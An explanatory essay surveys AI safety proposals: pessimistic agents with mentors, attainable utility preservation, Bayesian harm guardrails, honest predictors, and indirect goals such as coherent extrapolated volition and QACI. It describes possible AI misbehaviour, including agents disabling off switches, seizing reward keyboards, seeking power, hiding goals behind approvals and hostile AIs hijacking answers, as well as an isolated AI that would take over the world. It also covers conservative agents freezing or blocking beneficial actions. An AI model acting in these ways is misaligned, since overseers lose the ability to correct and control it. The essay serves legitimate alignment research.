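Now suppose V is "keep what works", but the designers never thought of it, so the table has only its first two columns. The expected value of throwing everything out rises to 9.1, and its worst case rises to 6, above the 5 for removing the rubbish. Both rules now select throwing everything out, for a loss of 23.

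Adding more goals causes the opposite problem. Suppose the designers include a goal, with a probability of one in a million, that assigns −40 to any disturbance of the shed because rare bats live there. The expected values barely change, but the worst-case planner leaves the shed alone. For almost any action, somebody can imagine a goal that rates it very badly, so a long enough list stops the robot from acting.

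The rule also compares scores from different goals. Adding 30 to every score in the "keep what works" column doesn't change the choice of a robot that maximises expected value, but it raises the worst case for throwing everything out to 6, and the worst-case planner switches to that action. Designers can avoid this by having the robot compare losses, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one under the same goal. Removing the rubbish then falls short by at most 5, while throwing everything out can fall short by 23. Multiplying a goal's scores by a constant can still change the choice.

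### A pessimist with a mentor

The obvious way to avoid both a missing V and paralysis is to use evidence to decide which candidates count. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an ideal agent that does this. The agent's hypotheses are world-models, each predicting what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after any series of actions. Two models can therefore describe the same physical world but differ in what earns reward.

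The agent updates the probabilities of its models as it learns. At each step, it collects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a fixed number β. It then plans for the worst of the models it has collected. If the shed robot worked this way with β = 0.95, it would keep all three goals and remove only the rubbish. With β = 0.8, it would keep only the two most likely goals and throw everything out. It would not consider the bats in either case. Some restriction of this kind seems necessary, because in earlier experiments that Cohen and Hutter cite, planning for the worst of all possible outcomes did more harm than good.

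A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it may never learn which of them are safe. The agent therefore has a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking shrinks to zero.

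Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, for example an explosion at a factory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of a particular world-model, μ_E. This model matches the real world exactly until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No observation made before E can count against μ_E relative to the true model, because the two make the same predictions. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore stays among the models the agent plans for. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or, if every action has that value, asks the mentor.

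The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, which is a large advantage over a written list of forbidden outcomes, since such a list omits whatever its writers forgot. But the theorem assumes that the true world-model is among the agent's hypotheses and that a reasonably efficient program could recognise E. The theorem also gives no protection against harms that have already happened once. And the agent is a mathematical ideal that nobody could compute except with very simple sets of models.

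The required β can be extremely close to 1. If μ_E has a prior probability of one in a billion, keeping the chance of causing E below 1% requires 1 − β to be one in a hundred billion. The agent must then plan for a vast number of strange hypotheses, any one of which can rule out a plan. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor make every decision for a while at the start, which should raise the probabilities of the true model and μ_E in proportion.

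E can also be a good event, so the reasoning that stops the agent from causing the first explosion also stops it from producing the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor takes the decisive step. Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform human mentors on many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain.

They had wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approached 1, and they give an example in which it doesn't. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, "heads", which earns a reward of 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5. However high β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer who suspects a bias will eventually become 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

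This failure exposes a weakness in the safety theorem, even though choosing heads more often is an improvement. "The observer becomes 99% sure" is an event that has never happened before. It is certain to happen, and when β is very close to 1, the mentor, not the agent, almost certainly makes the final choice that completes it. In the same way, an agent could bring a factory to the brink of an explosion and hand over to a mentor who doesn't see the danger, and this would still satisfy the theorem.

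Pessimism might also discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose the agent can't tell whether its reward is the number someone types at a keyboard or the satisfaction of its operators. An ordinary maximiser might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimist that considers both possibilities would value the seizure no more highly than the operators' satisfaction with it, which would be low. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument and say that the worry about tampering deserves more weight than this reassurance.

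### Keeping other goals achievable

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids assuming that designers can write down a reasonable set of goals to plan for. It treats specification as a repeated process in which designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and correct the reward. An early mistake matters most if the agent does something irreversible, because correcting the reward can't repair broken equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the intended goal V later, even though it doesn't yet know what V is.

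Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises the agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Write Q_i(s, a) for the total future reward, with later rewards counting slightly less, that the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that goal. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The agent maximises

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \lvert Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\rvert}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

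where R is the written reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, which would be worth 10, 8 and 12 if it did nothing. A short route to its destination earns a reward of 1 but jams a crate in a corner, which changes those values to 10, 2 and 9. The total change is 9 out of 30, or 0.3. A detour earns 0.9 and changes the values by only 0.3 out of 30, or 0.01. Each route's score is its reward minus λ times this proportional change. With λ = 0.67, the short route scores 0.80 and the detour 0.89, so the robot takes the detour. With λ = 0.3, the short route scores 0.91 and the detour just under 0.90, so the robot takes the short route and jams the crate.

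The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues generated them by giving every state a random reward, without including anything like "don't jam crates". This works if very different goals depend on the same things. A jammed crate hinders any goal that involves moving the crate or using the space around it, probably including V. Five random goals were enough in their crate experiment. If the values of different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have needed an enormous number before one happened to protect the crate.

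They tested the method on five small grids. In three of them, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, reach it without bumping into a person, or leave an off switch alone even though this meant being shut down before it could finish. In the other two, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back afterwards, or let a pallet reach the person waiting for it. The table records whether each version achieved the best outcome. Relative reachability is an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach.

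| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP, with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison with the starting state | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Comparison with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
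| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Much depends on the choice of baseline, the situation with which the agent compares the effects of its actions. An agent that compares the world with its starting state counts every change as its own effect, even the movement of a clock's hands, and in the test it stopped the pallet. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent's help. At each step, full AUP compares acting now with doing nothing now, so it penalises the rescue only once and gives the agent no reason to undo it.

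AUP penalises gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve almost nothing under any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve.

It also explains why the agent has to plan ahead. Suppose shutdown is two steps away and the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step. With the discount the researchers used, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because an agent that cared only about staying on would disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty is based on a difference of 1. The full version compares acting once and then doing nothing for several steps with doing nothing throughout. In the second case the agent ends up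 switched off, so the difference is large.

AUP can also paralyse an agent. In most of these grids, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, which made the penalty exactly λ. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. The researchers suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safer than raising λ from zero, but it assumes that useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour.

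### From small grids to larger systems

The original grids had only dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, while the fragile green patterns around it had no effect on its reward. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. They used a single auxiliary goal, taken from a neural network trained to compress images of the game into one number.

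| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, fewer green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Building, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Building, with random growth nearby | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These reductions are useful but fall far short of eliminating side effects. With a cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, an agent caused fewer side effects in several tasks but earned less reward, and it usually earned none where cells grew at random. At the highest settings of λ, the AUP agent stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals also gave disappointing results, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the small grids. The penalty applies only to what the agent eventually learns to do, so the agent can still cause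 serious damage during training.

Auxiliary goals measure what the agent could do, so they can miss harm to others. A factory robot might poison a river by pouring solvent down a drain. It could still perform every task in the building, so a penalty based on those tasks would be close to zero. The SafeLife paper acknowledges that an agent's estimates of its own options may miss distant effects. Designers could add an auxiliary goal about the river, but only if they thought of the river in advance. The paper also points out that some environments have no way to do nothing. For example, letting go of the controls of a car on a motorway is not a safe baseline.

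Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), restates the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent the true goal only after it has been acting for some time. Until then, the agent should maximise its average performance over the goals it might later be given. This framing explains why it makes sense to keep options open, but it again requires a list of plausible goals and their probabilities. Turner also says he has not found a method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

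AUP also gives designers no principled way to choose λ. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while a language-model agent is running, and replace the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker AI overseers. λ goes up after a violation and down slightly after a safe step. They prove that the average rate of violations settles at or below a chosen target if the baseline action is safe and the overseers' scores for every other action differ from those for the baseline. In one text-based adventure game with a target of 10%, the agent committed ethical violations in 10.9% of steps, compared with 21.5% without the penalty. As Overman and Bayati note, an average rate is the wrong thing to control when a single violation would be a catastrophe.

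### Blocking actions that might cause harm

For rare catastrophes, it makes more sense to check each action before the agent takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail, a separate system that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members have different theories about the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the members vote, a majority can overrule the one who correctly predicts a disaster. Listening to the most worried member avoids this, but then a single member with an implausible theory can block every action. They propose listening to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

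Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 10% chance of causing harm, and three theories fit the data to different degrees.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.2 | 2% |
| C | 0.1 | 60% |

The average chance of harm is about 6.5%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the action. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, it keeps all three theories, puts the risk at 60% and blocks the action. Raising α to 0.15 excludes theory C, which lowers the estimated risk to 2%, so the guardrail allows the action.

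Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true risk never exceeds the guardrail's estimate, for any action at any time. The data need not be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes. But if the true theory has a prior probability of 1% and the designers want to be 95% sure, α must be below 0.0005, so the guardrail must take into account theories with only about one two-thousandth of the total probability. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory has a prior probability of zero.

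The experiment used a game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain threshold set off an explosion and ended the game. The agent therefore had a reason to seek the outcomes that the guardrail was supposed to prevent. There were 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so the theorem gave no assurance when α was above about 0.001. With a very low α, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, and the agent earned little reward. With a high α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of very dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment supports the theorem but not the claim that this caution gives a better trade-off between safety and reward in practice.

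Even a guardrail that used the true risks could fail. When it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the agent lost many games, because small risks accumulate. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of the game's 25 steps would survive only about 7% of the time. A limit on each action therefore has to be much stricter than the total risk people are willing to accept.

The guardrail also has to learn from records what harm is. "Harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" are different theories, but they make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so no amount of accurate data can favour the right one. If α is low enough, the guardrail will probably keep both. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering is harmful under the right theory. After a successful attempt, the false records would count as evidence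 against the right theory.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extended the idea in 2025 by proposing a "Scientist AI" as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would estimate the probability of harm from each proposed action and favour the safest option when some interpretations of a policy suggested harm. It could also refuse questions with a nearly impossible premise, because its probabilities for them would be unreliable.

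A guardrail helps only if its estimates are honest. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the possibility that training accidentally produces a predictor that approves harmful actions to pursue a hidden goal. In their design, training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove that the probability of producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy before training, and C measures how much training can increase that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion.

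The theorem is informative only if R and C are small, and the paper argues that they are but does not measure them. It argues that R is small because a disaster would require many coordinated underestimates of risk. If a disaster took 50 wrong approvals, and a random predictor gave each one independently with probability 0.1, only one predictor in 10⁵⁰ would give them all. But one misconception, such as a belief that a certain chemical is harmless, could cause all 50. The paper argues that C is small because training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. This argument is more convincing, though a dangerous predictor could still share some feature that training does favour.

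The 2026 design also drops some of the earlier caution. It is meant to predict the average over all theories, with a safety margin for errors in calculation, so in the example with three theories its target would be 6.5%, not 60%. The safety result uses that average as its standard and doesn't establish whether the available data are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

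The predictor gives no answer by default, and the guardrail withholds an answer only if giving it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. Sensible advice will therefore pass when silence is also dangerous, as when someone has swallowed poison. But the test measures only how likely harm is, not how severe. If harm is already likely, an answer that makes it much worse without making it more probable will also pass.

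## Goals defined by what people would decide after reflection

A list of candidate goals protects people only if it contains the intended goal, V, or something close to it. An indirect goal needs no such list because it defines a process instead of stating values. The process is usually some people thinking for a very long time in good conditions, and the agent takes the result as its goal. In the simplest version, from Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the utility of a world is how good the author would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

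Suppose the owner of the cauldron gives the robot the goal "a full cauldron is worth 1", which assigns no value to a dry floor. If the owner instead defines the goal as whatever they would write after a hundred years' thought, then "a full cauldron is worth 1" is only a first draft, and they would probably notice within a minute that it leaves out the floor. The robot has no reason to resist this correction, because its goal was always whatever the owner would write after that reflection.

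We can write any such goal as

$$U = R(h, e)$$

where h describes the people who reflect, e describes the conditions they reflect in, and R runs the process and turns the outcome into a goal. The people can repair whatever they would notice and are able to change, such as false beliefs, bad drafts and moral views they would later be ashamed of. They usually can't repair h, e or R. If h describes the wrong person, that person will think carefully and produce the wrong values.

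### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's "volition" is box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. To extrapolate volitions, an AI would model each person's mind and predict what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agree across humanity.

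Knowing more isn't always enough to correct a person's decision, so Yudkowsky also considers what they would want if they were more the person they wish to be. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If Fred's hatred faded as he wishes, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

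Three quantities describe how far to trust a prediction of this kind. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today. The AI considers the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

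The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky considers this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Preventing something by mistake usually removes only one option among many, whereas bringing something about by mistake commits everyone to a single course. The rule could still do harm, for example if the AI mistakenly blocked a cure for a disease.

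The extrapolation is only a starting procedure, or "initial dynamic". Its most important task is to work out what procedure people would want in its place, which might be a different way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers therefore need to make the first version good enough for that task, rather than good enough to run the world forever.

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky noticed that this power to rewrite conflicts with the rules about agreement. If every positive act needs broad agreement, so does replacing a mediocre first version, and people might never reach that agreement. He decided that the first version should have these rules, including the asymmetry between "do this" and "stop", only if they don't obstruct rewriting. For a similar reason, he rejects extrapolating each individual separately. A collective procedure can produce a decision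 to leave individuals alone, but separate procedures can't change the rules for how they interact, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first attempt.

If spread and muddle are too high, the young AI must leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". This should catch a model of people that makes erratic predictions, but not one that is confidently wrong. Yudkowsky points out that someone could call a program a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Such a program might report very little spread.

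The people being extrapolated can correct a great deal, including the programmers' morals and the decision to count only humans, but not their own starting point. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standard. The process might also work as designed and still produce something terrible. If only 20% of extrapolated people cared about fairness, the other 80% might allow anyone with enough computing power to create minds and torture them, or might exclude the 20% from the process.

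He refuses to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote down would be wrong. He suggests instead that the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. The programmers could switch the AI off but not steer it, and could try perhaps three designs, which would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. A judge could recognise a galaxy full of smiley faces as a bad outcome. Subtler cases are harder to judge, because a person from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been appalled by some of the improvements.

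Some people may not want their values extrapolated. In a comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a reader worries that status games may lead people to want their moral views kept as they are, without further reflection. The AI would have to decide whether to respect that wish before it knew whether the person would still hold it after reflecting.

Modelling people accurately could also create conscious simulations of them. A coarser model might avoid this and still support some conclusions, such as Yudkowsky's example of 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. But he concedes that coarser models could be systematically biased, even about which simulations are conscious.

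### A person with an unlimited computer

The 2004 essay contains no mathematics for this. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) proposes what was, to Christiano's knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The definition starts with data from scans of one person's brain. An exhaustive search, which exists only in the mathematics, finds a model that explains the data. The definition then places the modelled person in an environment with a computer that has unlimited time and memory. A standard mathematical description of this computer is enough, so nobody has to build it. When the person has finished, the process outputs a single number, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible.

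The agent can influence the number because the person can use the computer to simulate worlds like ours, find the agent in them and base the number on what it does. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to write down but far too large to count.

The imagined person doesn't have to work alone or know any moral philosophy at the start. They can make their surroundings pleasant, run copies of themselves as colleagues, and simulate whole societies to find better thinkers. They can also correct technical choices. Arbital's essay argues that a goal's author can hand over the theory of rational choice as well as the values, by defining the best act as the one the imagined person would recommend after reflection.

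But a mistake in the brain model affects everything the person does afterwards. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* takes hunger as an example. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But people may care about the hungry partly because they can suffer from hunger themselves, so the technical decision about whether to include it is also partly a moral one.

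The environment can also corrupt the person. Someone with unlimited computing power might create an attractive companion, then better entertainment, and never return to the task. Isolation might make them ill or resentful. They would soon realise that they were hypothetical, and Christiano acknowledged that this could change their views on how much hypothetical people matter. If their values are partly selfish, they might tell the agent to serve them and neglect the real people outside.

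Even a wise person could accidentally start a program that never stops, and the process would then output nothing. Cutting off every program after a million years would prevent this, but the person will eventually need programs that run longer, and no general method can tell in advance whether a program will stop. In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested giving the imaginary computer an instruction that reports whether a program ever stops. That would solve the person's problem but make the output harder for the real agent to predict.

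### Finding a question in the world

Leake and Persson's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), does not require writing down a model of a brain. It is the first half of Orthogonal's plan to write a formal goal that leads to good worlds when an agent pursues it, and then build an AI that takes such a goal as input.

The group wants the goal to be "eventually aligned", meaning that it is safe at every level of capability above some threshold. A mathematical definition doesn't break when the agent's picture of the world changes, so the agent's estimates of it can keep improving. But the agent understands its goal least well at the beginning, so the designers must make sure the agent is already above the threshold when they start it.

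In the physical world, a computer generates a very large random file, called the question, and a person has about a week to write another file, the answer. The designers start the AI afterwards. The mathematics defines what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a good goal.

A world with six cells shows how one file can replace another. Suppose the cells contain 1 0 1 1 0 0 and the question file is "11", in the third and fourth cells. One program, f, splits the world into the file and everything else. Another, g, puts them back together. Given the file "01" and the same remainder, g produces 1 0 0 1 0 0, which is the world as it would have been with that question. Suppose the "person" in this world always answers by writing the question backwards in the last two cells. Running the world forward then gives the answer "10", although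 nobody asked "01".

Another pair of programs could read the question file from right to left. That pair also finds "11", but it inserts "01" as "10", so the person gets the wrong question. The ambiguity arises because "11" is the same in both directions, as are half of all two-bit files. The chance that a random one-gigabyte file is the same in both directions is one in 2 to the power of four billion. Long random files therefore remove most accidental ambiguity.

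### One query through the formalism

The full definition must identify the right universe as well as the right file. Leake and Persson begin with a distribution over possible starting states of a universe, each of which includes its laws of physics. Within each universe, they look for a large piece of data that identifies our world, such as a copy of Wikipedia, and then for the question file q in that data's future. They also require q to come before a second identifying piece of data, created after the question but before the AI's launch. This helps to distinguish the original question from later copies.

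The definition locates a file using every pair of programs f and g that can remove it from a state of the world and insert any other file of the same length. It gives more weight to pairs that are simple and fast, and to those whose altered worlds share most of their past with the real one. This gives a function γ_q that maps any new question q′ to the state of the world that would have contained it.

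Suppose q′ is the text "return a good scoring of actions", padded to the right length. The definition inserts it and follows the laws of physics forward from γ_q(q′). It now needs to find the person's answer without knowing what the answer says. A short message could turn up anywhere by chance, so the answer file has to carry a signature:

$$\mathrm{Sign}(\pi, q') = \mathrm{Hash}(\pi \,\|\, q') \,\|\, \pi$$

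Here π is the content of the answer, ‖ joins two strings, and Hash produces a long string that is expensive to calculate and almost impossible to hit by luck. Leake and Persson provisionally make it 2³¹ bits long, which would take up about 268 megabytes of a one-gigabyte file. The weight of a possible answer π is then

$$\mathrm{QACI}(q')(\pi) = \sum_{\gamma_r} \mathrm{Loc}\big(\text{future of } \gamma_q(q'),\ \mathrm{Sign}(\pi, q')\big)(\gamma_r)$$

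where Loc is the search for a file that I have just described in words for q, and the sum adds up all the ways of finding the signed answer in the altered future. For each pair of programs, Loc keeps only the matching states with the most weight. These are meant to be the earliest ones, so that a person who answers within the week counts for more than an AI that later fills the universe with signed answers of its own.

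Finally, π is treated as a mathematical formula. If it is valid, it gives every action available to the AI a score between 0 and 1. The definition combines the scores from all the universes and locations found, perhaps by averaging them, and the AI looks for one action with a high combined score. In *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, Leake expects this action to build and start a better AI.

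A week is too short to work out what humanity should want, so the person can answer with a formula that contains another query, with their notes as the new question. The next version of the person starts with no memory of that week, reads the notes, and can pass on better ones. The query can also include mathematical expressions that no real computer could evaluate, and the next version will receive the results.

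A long chain needs spare copies of each week. If each week has a 1% chance of going wrong, perhaps because the person has an accident, a chain of 1,000 weeks succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. If each week has three independent copies and fails only when all three go wrong, the chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. Leake proposes large networks of queries for this reason. But copies of one person share that person's blind spots. Someone might also start a dangerous AI during the imagined week, and it could take over the answer file in every copy. Leake lists this kind of takeover as an unsolved problem.

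### When the definition finds the wrong data

The people in a QACI query can fix a bad draft, a mistaken moral view or a poor theory of choice, since these are in files they can rewrite. They can also decide that future people should keep reflecting. Leake uses this to answer the worry that the AI would lock in one person's opinions from one week. In Leake's view, a reasonable person would ask for a world in which people can examine their own values and choose which to keep, not one in which everyone is forced to watch the most popular television programme of 2023.

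The people whose reflection defines the goal can't correct the formalisation if its search finds somebody else instead. Leake distinguishes naive mislocations, where the programs pick out something irrelevant, from adversarial ones, where an intelligent system has arranged for the programs to find its own data. Naive mislocations should mostly behave like noise. Adversarial ones are more dangerous, as a small example with two actions shows.

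| Source of the scores | Share of weight | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended people | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hostile AI in another universe | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.575 | 0.625 |

The intended people prefer A and have twice the hostile AI's weight, but B wins because their scores are moderate and the hostile AI's are extreme. If the intended people scored B at zero, A would win. Leake suggests giving extreme scores less weight, giving each source a fixed budget of votes, or using a bargaining rule called Rose that is meant to resist threats.

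An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, considers asking which of two actions is better, then asking again with the order reversed. Counting only consistent answers would exclude any source that always picks the first option. It would remove only half of random answers, on average, but the rest would favour each action equally often. It would not exclude a hostile AI, which can answer consistently.

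The shares of weight depend on the prior, which gives more weight to universes and programs with shorter descriptions. In the version Leake and Persson sketch, each extra bit of description divides the weight by four. If a hostile AI's universe and the programs that find its data take 20 fewer bits to describe than ours, they get about a trillion times as much weight, other things being equal. Even the choice of programming language for the descriptions could make that much difference. The intended people can't correct the prior, because it determines how much their answer counts.

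Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a related design, PreDCA ("Precursor Detection, Classification, and Assistance"). According to Leake, the AI works out where it is in the universe and looks for the agent that caused it to exist, which should be its user. It then checks that this is the right kind of agent, infers the agent's utility function and maximises it. PreDCA doesn't need a question file, but its tests must avoid mistaking a nearby fly or the process of evolution for the user. It also has to infer values from what an agent does, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be impossible without further assumptions. QACI avoids that inference by asking the person to write the values down.

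### Can the agent tell what its goal says?

No agent could calculate any of these definitions exactly, but *The formal goal is a pointer* argues that it doesn't have to. If an intractable process would end in human values, a sufficiently intelligent AI will realise this and work out the values by easier means. The essay also acknowledges that if the process would end somewhere else, the AI will realise that too and pursue the wrong thing.

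The comparison with prime numbers shows when the reply works. Nobody can count the primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, but a standard formula gives their number to within a tiny fraction of a percent. There is no known practical method for finding whether that number is odd or even. An agent can make good guesses about what these people would decide if the problem is like estimating the number of primes. If the decision depends on small accidents during centuries of imagined thought, predicting it is more like finding whether the number is odd or even. Even guesses that are good on average may not be enough, because an agent that searches for the action with the highest estimated score will tend to find actions it has overestimated.

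Wei Dai made a sharper objection to Christiano's version. Christiano had argued that an agent can know some things about U without computing it. People can tell that the imagined person would condemn torture, so an agent that can follow any reasoning people can follow should be able to tell too. Dai proposed replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash of the data, a string that is easy to calculate from the data but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would begin with an exhaustive search for the data that match the hash, so it would still pick out the same person. People who knew where the hash came from would still know that torture was bad according to U, but an agent that had only the formula would not.

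Christiano also suggested that an agent unable to follow people's reasoning could use their understanding of one another, or simply ask them. Dai doubted this too, because the agent would first need a usable model of a person, and nobody knows how to define a word like "torture" formally enough to answer the agent's questions. The hash may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, because if the original brain data are still on a computer somewhere, the agent can hash them in seconds and see that they match. QACI relies on the same advantage, since a long random file is easy to recognise. But the agent must still get from the file to a person and then to that person's values, and Dai doubted that an early AI could do this even with the unhashed data.

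Christiano later treated this as a basic concern about the 2012 definition, and tried to define utility through questions that a capable AI should find easy. In this version, real people the AI is protecting say what they want for their own future, and can leave the decision to their later selves. The AI has to predict people much like those it already knows, rather than someone alone with an infinite computer. Critics pointed out that some later selves might live in futures the AI considers very unlikely, where its predictions would be poor. Christiano also saw that people might hide an early mistake, because admitting it would lead the AI to choose a different future in which they would not exist.

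### Influence from outside

In Christiano's 2012 version, the imagined people simulate the agent, which lets it affect the final number. The agent might also affect how they decide to calculate that number. For example, they might choose an easy definition of a good world over a demanding one because they predict that the agent will otherwise do serious damage. One participant in the 2012 discussion came to see this as a strong argument against indirect goals in general.

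The usual reply is that a threat can't influence people who never find out about it. The imagined people should start without any information from the agent and avoid simulating it until they know how to do so safely. This seems right as a precaution, but it depends on the people following it and on nobody in their simulated societies accidentally building a similar AI. In QACI, the week takes place before the launch and the scoring formula takes no input from the AI, so the real agent cannot reach the person who answers. A person who used the mathematical queries to predict the agent would lose that protection.

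### Harm before the goal is clear

An agent may do a lot of damage while it is still working out what its goal requires. For example, the quickest way to predict centuries of thought might be to turn the planet into computers. Defenders of indirect goals answer that even a partly informed agent should see that the imagined people would probably object to this.

The strength of this answer depends on how much value the agent loses by being careful. Suppose a fast plan uses up everything, including people, and is worth 1 if people have no value under the goal and 0 if they do. A careful plan is worth 0.999 in both cases. The agent should be careful if it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that people have value under the goal. If the careful plan were worth only 0.5, that chance would have to be above 50%. An agent in the position Dai describes, with no idea what its formula refers to,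 would have no more reason to expect the goal to favour protecting people than harming them.

At this stage, Leake relies on isolating the agent rather than on its caution. The first AI's only goal would be a high score for its single output, and Leake says it would take over the world for more computing power if it could. The designers would therefore have to isolate it so well that the chosen action was its only useful influence on anything outside. This requirement isn't part of the goal, and reflection by the imagined people couldn't make up for a failure to meet it.

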